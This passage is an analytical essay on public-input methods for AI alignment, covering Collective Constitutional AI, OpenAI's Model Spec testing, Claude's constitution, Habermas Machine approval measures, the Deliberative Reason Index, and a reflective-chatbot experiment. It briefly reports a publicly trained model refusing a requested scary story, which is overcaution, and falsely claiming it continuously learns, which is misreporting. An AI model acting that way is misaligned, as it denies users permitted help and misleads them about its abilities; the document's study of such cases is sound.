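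Answers to individual prompts show that a principle can differ from what participants wanted when they agreed to it. When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model told one, and the public model refused, saying it did not feel comfortable. The refusal follows from "least scary", but a participant who agreed that an AI should not be scary was probably not thinking of people who ask for a ghost story. But the public model explained at length why the moon landings were real, while the standard model said it had no view on such a controversial claim. Two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so these examples can't show how common such differences are.

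The experiment also did not measure how closely the model followed each principle. *C3AI* notes that this had not yet been studied for constitutional training in general. Participants therefore could not find out whether the principles they had proposed made any difference.

### The case for and against editing

Public input needs some editing before it can be used to train a model. If the organizers had kept every duplicate, an obvious idea submitted by forty people would have outweighed an important idea that only one person submitted. They could not train a chatbot that lacked internet access to follow current events, however many people wanted it to. A list that includes both liberty above the common good and the common good above liberty gives a model no guidance on which to put first. Reading "Never sexually harass" as a rule about chatbots and users takes some interpretation, but that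 is better than deleting the statement as incomplete.

But the editors' own values can enter at the same points without anyone noticing. Whether a chatbot should report illegal activity is partly a technical question, but it also raises serious questions about privacy and the role of AI companies. By removing the statement as irrelevant, the organizers lost the chance to learn what people thought. They also applied the feasibility test inconsistently. They kept a principle favouring "learning from mistakes and improvement", although the model could not learn from its conversations. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed that it continuously learned and improved. The standard model answered, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training.

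The argument from contradiction is also weaker than it looks. The consensus formula removed the conflicting statements about liberty and the common good without any editor having to choose between them, but subtler conflicts remained. Under one principle, the model should choose the response most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter", while under others it should choose the least toxic or least intrusive one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. These trade-offs matter more to many users than the principles do, because most people want a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless but disagree about what it should do when it cannot be both.

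The organizers' decisions were all reasonable, but each had at least one defensible alternative. Together, those alternatives could have produced a noticeably different constitution.

| Decision | A defensible alternative |
|---|---|
| Whom to screen in | Teach newcomers about chatbots first, then let them vote |
| Which statements to seed | Take the seeds from a pilot group of participants |
| What to remove | Let people vote on untrainable statements and publish the result |
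| How many opinion groups to recognize | Repeat the calculation with three or four groups |
| Where to set the cut-off | Fix the level of agreement beforehand and accept any number of principles |
| What to merge | Keep duplicates as a rough sign of how much an idea matters |
| How to reword | Ask participants to approve the instructions |
| How often to use each principle | Use principles in proportion to their support |

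Huang and colleagues documented most of this by publishing both constitutions, a table of the statements they merged, the anonymized votes and the computer notebook they used to build the constitution. Outsiders can therefore recompute the consensus scores and see which statements a different cut-off would have included.

Checking the editors' judgement would require a record of whether each of the 1,127 submitted statements survived, which principle it ended up in, and, if someone removed it, why. It would also help to know where the three people who merged statements disagreed. A second team could build its own constitution from the same submissions without seeing the first. If the two constitutions were nearly the same, the editors' values could not have mattered much. If they differed, someone would have to train a model on each to find out whether the differences affect its answers.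 Huang and colleagues similarly call for tests of how sensitive the results are to their choices.

### Later public input at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's 2025 method avoided some of these problems and created others. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries helped test the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

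Participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings, but did not write rules or read the Model Spec. This addresses one criticism Huang and colleagues make of their own experiment, that people voted on abstract principles without seeing how those principles would affect a chatbot's answers. Someone who saw a chatbot refuse to tell a ghost story could have objected. But OpenAI chose the prompts, as Anthropic and CIP had chosen the seeds.

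The company then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranker about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned the limits of acceptable speech, such as political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, random guessing would reach 50 percent, so 80 is good but not overwhelming. The score may also overstate how well the Spec itself matches people's views. OpenAI notes that it had already trained the ranker on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec, so some of the agreement might have appeared with a different Spec or none at all.

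OpenAI tried two methods for turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the rankings, suggested new wording and tested whether it made the ranker agree with people more often. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked these against the reasons participants had given. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. However, having a researcher read every response becomes impractical with many more participants.

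OpenAI's staff adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. They considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as whether a permissive rule on political content could allow mass manipulation. They exercised more editorial discretion than Anthropic did in its experiment, where a formula determined which statements passed. OpenAI's discretion is also easier to see, because the company says openly that public preferences were one consideration among several. OpenAI published its data but did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, an omission it lists among the limitations. It has since described such exercises, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

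Anthropic used at least one idea from its experiment in its products. According to its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company added a principle about respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution, based on the Collective Constitutional AI research.

In January 2026 the company published a very different kind of constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and they explain their reasons at length. The web version credits Amanda Askell with most of the text and acknowledges contributions from many people "at Anthropic and beyond" and from several Claude models. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the outside contributors included experts in law, psychology and philosophy. The company consulted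 reviewers it chose, which can greatly improve a document but cannot show that the public supports it.

The new format also makes the 2023 method hard to repeat. A short statement that wins a vote can easily become a short instruction, but no one can assemble a long, reasoned essay from thousands of "agree" and "disagree" votes. The public could still comment on drafts of the essay or, as OpenAI's participants did, judge how a model that follows it behaves in particular cases.

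In May 2026, Anthropic reported in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it had also held dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and planned to include a broader range of people. Such conversations can bring out reasons that a vote would miss, but they have no equivalent of the 0.723 cut-off, so an outsider cannot tell which comments should have led to a change.

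Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution, perhaps in important ways, but the document does not specify who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. He wants Anthropic to commit to consulting at least Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to say publicly when it overrides either of them. That would make revisions easier to follow, though it would not give the public a say in them.

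## What participants' approval measures

Researchers count people's approval as a sign of success for all three systems, but they mean different things by it. Suppose Ewa, who thinks a dying patient should decide who visits, reads her group's statement. She might agree with it. She might disagree but find it well argued. She might feel it represents her because it mentions the patient's wishes before deciding against them. Or she might think it ignores her but accept it because everyone had an equal say and her side lost. Any of these responses could be taken for endorsement, but one doesn't imply the others.

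### The questions researchers asked

| | Habermas Machine | Moral graph elicitation | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "Do you personally agree with this statement?", for each draft | Whether the person in a story became wiser | "Agree", "disagree" or "pass" on single statements |
| Quality of argument | A rating for each draft, whatever the participant's own opinion | None reported | None reported |
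| Feeling represented | Which text best expressed their current view, after each question | Whether their values "express what you care about", in a follow-up survey | None reported |
| Fairness | None reported | Whether their value had a fair place in the graph | None reported |

Nobody appears to have asked the participants in Collective Constitutional AI what they thought of the finished constitution or the model trained on it. Huang and colleagues report votes on single statements and mention a feedback form on the voting site, but they report no question about either. Paid raters from a separate platform, Surge AI, compared the two models' answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not judge whether the model behaved as the public had wanted.

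Huang and colleagues define success as behaviour consistent with the public's preferences, but acknowledge that they have no direct measure of it. They could have made a rough start on filling this gap by showing some of the original voters a few conversations with the model. For instance, voters could have read one in which the model refused to tell a scary story and said whether that was what they had meant.

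### Comparing the figures

The approval figures for the three systems can't be ranked against one another. The Habermas Machine figures mostly compare two texts, while the moral graph figures give the share of people who were satisfied.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators. The machine's had 1.36 times the odds of a higher agreement rating and 1.54 times the odds of a higher rating for argument. If a human's statement had an even chance of reaching a given point on the scale, the machine's would reach it about 58 percent of the time for agreement and 61 percent for argument. The lead is slightly larger for argument, as one would expect if the machine's main strength were its writing, but the two estimates are too close to be sure the difference is real.

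Participants also said which text best expressed their current view. They chose the final group statement in 66.6 percent of cases and their own original opinion in 33.3 percent. In 60.3 percent of cases, however, participants reported that their view had not changed. Since 66.6 and 60.3 add up to 126.9, participants must have both chosen the group statement and reported no change in at least 26.9 percent of cases. In those cases, they thought the machine had put their existing view better than they had, which is useful but isn't reflection.

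Klingefjord and colleagues report in their abstract that 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented by the moral graph process. They don't say there which survey question produced the figure. The closest question in the paper was "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as agreement.

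The paper describes the other headline figure, 89 percent, in three different ways. In the abstract, it is the share of participants who thought the final graph was fair. In the main text, it is the share who thought their own value had a fair position, and in the appendix, the share who thought the wiser value deserved to come first.

The main text's account of the procedure is the safest to rely on because it is the most detailed. In that account, participants saw their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. This arrangement may itself have made the ranking feel fair, since everyone who saw a value ranked above their own also saw one ranked below it.

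The moral graph's lead over the two Polis groups in the survey is also hard to interpret. One group repeated the Collective Constitutional AI exercise and the other considered how ChatGPT should answer the abortion question, so both spent most of their time judging other people's statements. The moral graph's participants had just worked with an interviewer that wrote down their value and asked whether the description was right. People who have just approved a description of their own value are likely to say that it expresses what they care about. Klingefjord and colleagues also note that they did not ask whether the right group of people had been consulted, or what anyone thought of a model that followed the graph.

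### Other reasons for a high rating

Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine on participants' ratings and rankings, then judged it largely by the same measures. The circularity is limited because the tests used new participants and some topics kept out of the training data, and because the human mediators, who were paid by results, were also working for the group's approval. Still, a high score shows only that the system has learned what people like. If people like some statements for bad reasons, the system has learned to write statements that appeal for those reasons.

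Participants may have preferred the machine's statements partly because they were longer. They averaged 125.9 words and the human mediators' averaged 105, although the researchers had tried over several pilots to get the humans to write more. Length affected participants' rankings and their ratings of both agreement and argument quality. After controlling for length, Tessler and colleagues still found more agreement with the machine's statements. They report this only for agreement, so length may explain some of the machine's lead in argument quality. The adjustment is also hard to interpret because extra words can be padding or can include a participant's point, and people are right to prefer a longer statement if it includes such a point.

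A separate group of 155 outside raters gave the detailed ratings of clarity, information and coverage of the majority's view, on which the machine did better, although the article's abstract attributes some of these judgements to participants. The raters also found the machine's statements less illogical and less likely to represent the writer's own opinion, which counts in the machine's favour because a mediator should not insert personal views.

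However, they saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or in how well the statements included the minority's view. The article's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which external judges rated the machine higher. A sample of 155 could miss a small difference, so the result doesn't prove that the two were equally fair.

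Vague wording can also attract agreement. An invented example, on one of the assembly's questions, is "Prison should be used only when it is truly necessary." Someone who wants to halve the prison population can strongly agree with this, and so can someone who wants to build ten more prisons and fill them. Both ratings would be honest, but the two people would still disagree as much as before about whether a first-time burglar should go to prison, because the statement doesn't specify when prison is necessary.

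How often a statement wins approval by being vague depends on the system. The reanalysis by Dong and colleagues found that vaguer statements from the Habermas Machine did not win over opponents, so vagueness is probably not the main reason for its ratings. The public constitution is more vulnerable to this problem. One of its principles is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", and it is hard to see why anyone would vote against that. Klingefjord and colleagues cite this principle and argue that methods that look for agreement across opposed groups tend to rank such statements highest.

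### Acceptance and legitimacy

If a rule will bind people, or a chatbot will advise them, their acceptance of it still matters in itself, not only as evidence of something deeper. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task of alignment is to find principles that people widely consider fair, not to identify the true moral theory and program it into machines. People who disagree with a principle may still be content with it if the process of choosing it gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

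Tessler and colleagues defend their results similarly, suggesting that users may endorse a group statement because it represents the outcome of a fair deliberation, a kind of "settled disagreement", even if it doesn't entirely match their view. That may be true, but their rating question asked whether participants personally agreed with the statement. A participant who thought the statement was wrong but the process was fair had no obvious way to say so, so the high ratings are poor evidence for settled disagreement in particular. A separate question about fairness would have provided better evidence, and Collective Constitutional AI, which relies on Gabriel's argument, could have benefited from one too.

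The reply does justify using approval for some purposes. For example, a company that trains a chatbot on rules the public rejects owes the public an explanation. But the Habermas Machine is named after a philosopher whose standard requires more than acceptance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarizes Habermas's view as holding that valid norms are those that everyone affected could agree to as participants in rational discourse. Approval ratings show that some people agreed, but not whether the discourse was rational or whether their agreement depended on its being rational.

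Zaghouani finds that critics of the system share the complaint that endorsement is not enough unless people can also trace what became of their contribution and challenge it. His alternative would still score statements on predicted endorsement, but it would also reward them for covering every cluster of opinion and representing minorities, and penalize them for leaving out important critiques. No experiment has tested this design yet, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each part.

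One result does connect agreement with a change of mind. The more a participant endorsed the final group statement, the more their later position reflected the other members' initial positions. Tessler and colleagues take this to suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. But the shift could also have come first, since a person who has already moved towards the group will like its statement more. Even if the statement did move people, the correlation doesn't show whether it did so by giving them a reason.

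### Harder tests of endorsement

Researchers could still ask "do you agree?" but under more demanding conditions, most simply by asking again after a delay. The members of DeepMind's three-week assembly, for example, could have rated the first week's questions again in the third. The article reports position ratings only from immediately before and after the deliberation. Research on deliberation among people has covered longer periods. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) uses a large experiment with a one-year component to examine whether people's considered judgements influence how they vote.

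Another option is to ask people whether they approve after they have read the best objection. The Habermas Machine already collects critiques that could be used for this. In the three main groups of experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time, and the preference held after controlling for length, but none of them had read anyone else's critique when they chose. If Dev read Ewa's complaint that the statement omits the question of what the patient wants, and still agreed in his final rating, his agreement would mean more. He should also see the best answer to her complaint, because a sharp objection with no reply can mislead people as easily as a smooth summary.

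Researchers can also quiz participants before and after deliberation on facts that don't depend on anyone's values, such as whether dying patients at this hospital have single rooms. A better score wouldn't show that anyone's values had improved, but a change of view without new knowledge or arguments would look more like conformity. The main studies of the three systems report no such quiz. The closest result is that moral graph participants felt they had learned something.

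At least one study of AI dialogue has gone beyond approval to measure behaviour. In the *Beyond argumentation* experiment, some people discussed abortion, handgun regulation or voter identification with an AI that questioned them about their views (Socratic dialogue), while others only had an AI correct their grammar. Participants with extreme positions became more moderate after the dialogue. They also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

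A donation is better evidence than a rating because it costs something. The transcripts suggest that people moderated their views because they considered other perspectives more, although the quality of their arguments did not improve. But the effect was concentrated among people who had low confidence at the start, were easily swayed by cues from political elites and had little contact with the other party. Those people may have had the most to learn from a new perspective, but they may also have been the easiest to influence.

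### The Deliberative Reason Index

The Deliberative Reason Index measures whether the members of a group connect reasons to conclusions in a similar way, which approval ratings can't measure. Before and after a discussion, each participant rates a set of considerations, typically 20 to 40 statements from public debate on the topic, and ranks a smaller set of policies. In the hospital example, a consideration might be "Noise at night slows recovery".

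Researchers then take every pair of participants and calculate two Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two people order the same items, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. One correlation compares the pair's considerations and the other their policies. If two people see the issue in the same way, they should want similar policies, and if they see it differently, they should want different ones. The two correlations should therefore be close. In the version that Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses, the index is

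DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ(considerations) − ρ(policies)|

where the average covers all n(n − 1)/2 pairs in a group of n. A perfect match gives 1, an average gap of 0.5 gives 0, and an average gap of 1 gives −1. (Larger gaps are possible in principle, so the formula can go below the −1 that Flechtner gives as its minimum.)

The table applies this to Amira, Dev and Ewa, with invented numbers. Each cell gives the correlation for considerations, the correlation for policies, and the gap between them.

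| Pair | Before | After they adopt one policy ranking | After they learn more and still disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira and Dev | 0.2, −0.5, gap 0.7 | 0.2, 1.0, gap 0.8 | 0.6, 0.5, gap 0.1 |
| Amira and Ewa | 0.1, −0.5, gap 0.6 | 0.1, 1.0, gap 0.9 | −0.2, −0.4, gap 0.2 |
| Dev and Ewa | 0.0, 0.7, gap 0.7 | 0.0, 1.0, gap 1.0 | 0.0, −0.3, gap 0.3 |
| **Index** | **−0.33** | **−0.80** | **0.60** |

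If all three adopt the mediator's policy ranking without changing how they see the issue, they agree completely and the index falls. If they learn more and Ewa realizes that she disagrees with the other two, the index rises, because their differences over policy now match their differences over what matters. Flechtner calls this shared understanding meta-consensus. A measure of group agreement would have scored the first outcome higher than the second.

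The index would give complete homogenization a perfect score, which is an important weakness for studying AI mediators. If a fluent statement changed people's considerations along with their policies, until everyone gave the same answers throughout, every correlation would be 1 and so would the index. Flechtner reports that earlier validation found the index robust to group conformity, and adds a second measure, the average distance between participants' answers, to show how varied a group was at the start and how much it converged. The second measure would reveal a loss of variety, but not whether the reasons people exchanged had justified it.

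*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues) applied the index to 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose in the vast majority. The size of the rise depended on the conditions, and building the participants into a group with shared norms of deliberation helped most. The Habermas Machine omits this step, since its participants never meet. The index might therefore rise less for them, or not at all, but nobody appears to have measured it.

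*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the index among the measures used in studies of AI-assisted deliberation, but the main studies of the three systems did not use it. Flechtner's own results come from 1,980 discussions held entirely among language models, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. These discussions scored about as well as human ones on the kind of procedural quality that the Discourse Quality Index measures. Gains on the Deliberative Reason Index were small and came mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. These results are not direct evidence about people who read a model's statement, but they are a reason not to infer good collective reasoning from text that is clear, respectful and well justified. Those qualities are most of what outside raters found in the Habermas Machine's statements.

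Writing new considerations for every topic takes work, which may be one reason the index is uncommon in AI experiments. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025), a thesis, tries to automate this with language models. If the same model wrote both the survey and the group statement, it might favour the same considerations in each, so a different model or a person should write one of them. DeepMind's participants already rated their positions before and after each session. Rating 20 considerations and ranking a few policies at the same two points would have added some minutes to an hour's work.

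## Whether people reason better or their views are only combined

Habermas Machine participants reported no change of view in 60.3 percent of cases, but in 66.6 percent they chose the final group statement as the best expression of their view. Some must therefore have preferred its wording to their own without changing their minds. Tessler and colleagues report that participants said they had moved closer to the group in 30.1 percent of cases and had changed their view in some other way in 4.6 percent.

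Most of the reported movement must have been slight. The group agreement index rose by the equivalent of one person in 25 changing sides, while seven or eight in 25 said they had come closer to the group. Some changes of side may have cancelled out, but many people probably stayed on the same side and held their view less firmly or added a condition to it. Self-reports are also imprecise, because people misremember what they thought 15 minutes earlier and may feel that they ought to have changed their view after spending that time on other people's opinions.

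### Four ways to end up behind a statement

Suppose Dev, who opposed night visits to dying patients, chooses his group's statement at the end. Several explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions. He may have taken up a reason, such as Ben's report that dying patients have single rooms. He may have conformed because he noticed he was outnumbered. The statement may simply have put his existing view into better words. Or he may have anchored on the text, meaning that he read several versions of one sentence and then started from it when asked for his opinion again.

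| Explanation | Does his position move? | What he could say afterwards | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking up reasons | Yes, towards the side with the better case | A consideration he had not weighed before | Taking the reasons out of the statement |
| Conformity | Yes, towards the majority | What most of the group thinks | Hiding how many people hold each view |
| Better wording | No | The same view, more clearly | Writing the statement as clumsily as he did |
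| Anchoring | Yes, towards the text | The statement's own phrases | Asking for his position before he sees the text |

Better wording is the easiest explanation for people who chose the statement and reported no change. It can't explain why positions moved.

Some evidence suggests a pull towards the majority. Members began on different sides in 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the three main cohorts. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. If people had switched sides at random, the minority would have grown more often than the majority, because a majority has more members to lose. But the minority grew too often for conformity to be the only explanation.

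Tessler and colleagues also checked whether people drifted to the majority because they had read so many statements that favoured it. They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers, to place every opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side did not move further towards the majority, though anchoring would predict that they should. The researchers conclude that the content of the statements caused the movement, not exposure to the majority's view. This null result is weak support for that conclusion because the measure is rough. The encoder's scores for people's opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions those people reported, and such imprecision can hide a real relationship.

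The virtual citizens' assembly provides better evidence against conformity. Before deliberation, 39 percent of members agreed that the UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter, and afterwards 51 percent did. Unless a great many members were neutral, most groups began with more opponents than supporters, so members who followed their group's majority would have lowered support. That leaves the two explanations raised earlier, that a good argument came up in many groups or that the statements were slanted.

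People who read one another's opinions without a mediator did not converge. This is evidence against conformity, but it also casts some doubt on the idea that people took up reasons. Those participants saw the others' reasons in full, so if a good reason were enough, some of them should have changed their views. Perhaps a reason is more persuasive once a mediator has picked it out and connected it to the other side's concerns. Or a shared text may change people's views in ways that have little to do with reasons.

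Lastly, as already described, endorsing the final statement was linked to being influenced by the other members' initial positions. Accepting the others' reasons, conformity and anchoring would each produce this link, so it is evidence only against better wording being the sole explanation.

Judging by these data, many participants had probably found a better way to say what they already thought, and others had changed their views for a mixture of causes that nobody has separated. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues infer from the reduced division only that "some amount of belief change occurred", and the evidence supports little more than that.

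### The dispute over consensus

Some political theorists object to optimizing for agreement at all. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández argues that DeepMind's researchers misunderstood the role of agreement in Habermas's theory. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas requires people to enter a discussion open to reaching agreement. Habermas calls this communicative action and contrasts it with strategic action, in which someone only wants to impose a position. This openness is a precondition of the discussion and doesn't imply that the discussion should end in agreement. According to Palomo Hernández, Habermas said in 2022 that consensus was unattainable.

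By this standard, Dev deliberates properly if he would change his mind for a good enough argument, even if he never hears one. The hospital group could still be split three to two at the end and have done everything Habermas asks, if each side had answered the other's objections.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating system produces, whether that agreement is morally inclusive, and what kind of rationality the system implies. As Zaghouani summarizes the argument, optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's communicative autonomy.

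Palomo Hernández also objects to how little the participants do. They write twice and evaluate twice, always in private, and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. He argues that the Habermas Machine treats preferences as formed outside the deliberation and then satisfies them as much as possible, whereas deliberative democracy is supposed to let people ask what their preferences should be. His description of the machine fits its reward model, which uses an opinion a person has already written to predict what they will like.

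The critique round doesn't fully answer him, because the critique goes to a language model. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users write but do not reflect on the norms behind their own conduct and change it accordingly. If that is right, Dev's objection doesn't reach anyone who could be convinced by it or tell him why it fails.

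Some of Palomo Hernández's criticisms go too far. He writes that the design rules out ending without explicit agreement, but only 38.6 percent of groups in the first main cohort were unanimous after deliberation. The rest ended with some disagreement or indecision on the original question. The system does always return a statement, though, so it cannot report that it found no common ground. He also calls its idea of fairness utilitarian. That description fits the averaging rule in the 2022 predecessor better than the later version, which counts rankings and never adds up how strongly people feel.

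The designers' idea of settled disagreement is also a reply to these critics, because it allows a group statement to describe a range of opinions instead of a single view. In the hospital group, such a statement might read, "We disagree about whether a family's need outweighs other patients' sleep, and we all accept that nobody should die alone." A group that endorsed this would have understood where its members agree and disagree. The designers also want the system to be one part of a larger deliberative process.

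It is hard to tell how often the system writes statements like that. Tessler and colleagues report that 96 percent of group statements fell within the range of the group members' opinions on the encoder's scale, and they describe the statements as compromises. But a statement that takes a middle position and one that describes the disagreement would both score near the middle. The measure therefore doesn't show whether the system resolves disagreements, records them or blurs them, and the system is trained to favour whichever kind of statement people like best.

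The critics want agreement to come from an exchange of reasons, and the designers want it to inform later decisions, so neither side values it for its own sake. If reasons produced the agreement, the objection to measuring agreement would be much weaker, but participants in the Habermas Machine studies were not asked which reasons had persuaded them.

### Thinking alone and arguing with others

The political theorist Robert Goodin's idea of "deliberation within" gives a reason to doubt Palomo Hernández's assumption that deliberation requires people to argue with one another. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* that, on Goodin's view, much of deliberation happens in a person's own head, as they take in information, weigh competing considerations and imagine how things look to others. Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found in a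 study of citizens' juries that members' attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussions.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for producing and judging arguments with other people. In their account, someone who reasons alone tends to collect support for what they already believe because nobody is there to object. When the same person argues with others, the others raise the objections.

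If Goodin is right, the Habermas Machine's private sessions could still involve real deliberation, as long as people use the statement to think through what the others care about. On Mercier and Sperber's account, however, Amira will spend her five minutes improving her own argument, and a smooth group statement is a poor substitute for Dev telling her she is wrong.

The effect of reflection also depends on how people do it. Most people overestimate how well they understand how everyday things and policies work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in 2013 that asking people to explain step by step how a policy would work reduced this overconfidence and made their views less extreme. Listing reasons for a position does not have the same effect. An interviewer who asks "how would that work?" might therefore help people in a way that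 writing alone would not. Li and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind that includes Bakker, tested this with a chatbot.

### Seven minutes with a reflective chatbot

The experiment involved 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group considered one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes; live facial recognition by the police; or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Participants read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

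- In the AI condition, 128 groups' members talked to a chatbot about their view.
- In the written condition, 132 groups' members answered three questions alone: what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone with a different view might argue.
- In the control condition, 131 groups' members watched an unrelated video.

After another survey, each group discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without any AI, and everyone then answered a last survey.

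The chatbot ran on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Its instructions covered the same topics as the three written questions, but it could follow up on what a person said. It had to keep its replies to two or three sentences, stay neutral, and avoid praising a view or raising many objections to it. It could not search the web, so when someone asked for a fact, it suggested they look it up.

#### How the researchers scored the discussions

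Li and colleagues used the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced in 2003 and which draws on Habermas's discourse ethics. The index was designed for parliamentary debates, so the team replaced its measure of participation with one of conversational engagement. Each relevant message receives a score on each of seven dimensions, and a group's score is the average total per message.

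| Dimension | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Does not respond to the others (0) | Responds to their points (1) |
| Level of justification | Gives no reason (0) | Gives at least two complete justifications (3) |
| Content of justification | Appeals to one group's interests (0) | Appeals to the common good or the worst off (2) |
| Respect for groups | Only negative about people the policy affects (0) | Something positive about them (2) |
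| Respect for demands | Only negative about others' proposals (0) | Something positive about them (2) |
| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores them (0) | Acknowledges and values them (3) |
| Constructive politics | Holds to a position (0) | Offers a compromise on the question itself (2) |

If Ewa writes "I'm against night visits", she scores 0 for justification. If she writes that night visits should stop because they wake other patients, who then recover more slowly, she scores 2 for connecting a reason to a conclusion.

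The index measures how people argue, regardless of whether they are right, so Ewa would get the same score even if night visits woke nobody. The index also rewards conciliation. Someone who explains carefully why no compromise is possible can score well on justification but gets zero for constructive politics. For a study of moral reflection, the scores for justification and counterarguments are therefore more informative than the total.

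#### What happened in the groups

Discussions after the chatbot were 0.31 standard deviations better than those after the video and 0.27 better than those after written reflection. Both differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The larger difference means that about 62 percent of groups in the chatbot condition scored above the median group in the video condition. Written reflection made no detectable difference compared with the video.

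The effects are modest: the gain over the control condition was 0.23 points on the index, while the four participants the paper describes in detail scored between 3.8 and 7.4. The improvement is also hard to attribute to any one dimension. Justification, counterarguments and consensus-building each rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the control condition, but none of these increases was significant by itself. Justification was significantly better than after written reflection.

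The gain over the control condition was 0.38 standard deviations in the 303 groups whose members began on opposite sides, and 0.04 in the 88 groups without opposed members. The second estimate is imprecise because there were so few of these groups, and its confidence interval includes a gain as large as 0.38. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who has just thought about how an opponent would argue can use that thinking in a discussion with one.

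The chatbot did not make people change their minds more. Between the first and last surveys, opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points in the AI condition, 0.76 after written reflection and 0.79 in the control condition, differences well within chance. The timing did differ. During the seven minutes, 30 percent of people who talked to the chatbot changed their rating, compared with 23 percent of those who wrote alone and 17 percent of those who watched the video. Control participants' opinions then moved more during the discussion.

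Seventeen percent of participants gave a different answer after watching seven minutes of irrelevant video, so some of the change in any before-and-after comparison is just people answering the same question slightly differently.

Attitudes towards opponents changed in a similar way. Before the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot reported understanding the other side's reasons better than people in either other condition. They also reported more empathy than people who had written alone. Most of these differences disappeared after participants talked to actual opponents for ten minutes. The chatbot users still felt more empathetic and better prepared than the people who had written alone, but they no longer differed significantly from the control group. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gave people some of the benefits they would have got from the discussion anyway,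 only earlier.

The survey results call for more caution than the main finding because the team made 36 comparisons across the two surveys without correcting for multiple comparisons. Nine were significant, and about two would be expected by chance alone.

#### One model as reflector and judge

Gemma 4 both helped people prepare and scored the discussions, so it may have scored discussions higher when people sounded like it. Its scoring instructions included only the policy and the discussion, not the group's condition, but people could still have used the chatbot's phrases in the discussion.

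Li and colleagues checked the judge, Gemma, by running it three times on every message, and its scores were consistent. They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger Google model, rescore everything, and the two models' group scores correlated at 0.88. Human raters scored 108 messages, with three raters for each. On the 89 messages that both the raters and Gemma considered relevant, total scores correlated at 0.70. Agreement was good on justification (0.74), weaker on counterarguments (0.49), and almost absent on respect for groups, where most messages get the same score.

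The judge is measuring something that people also recognize, particularly in justifications, but the checks give less support to the comparison between conditions. Two models from the same company may share a bias toward certain prose styles, and 89 messages are too few to show whether human raters would have found the same gain. The reported robustness tests change the statistical model and the weighting, but they do not recalculate the gain from Gemini's scores. Adding that calculation would be easy, though a larger human sample would be better.

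#### What the result means for the two theories

Li and colleagues think their experiment reconciles Goodin with Mercier and Sperber. People who wrote alone took slightly more extreme positions than the control group, as Mercier and Sperber would expect, while people who reflected with the chatbot did not. The team thinks Goodin's internal deliberation works when something provides a little friction.

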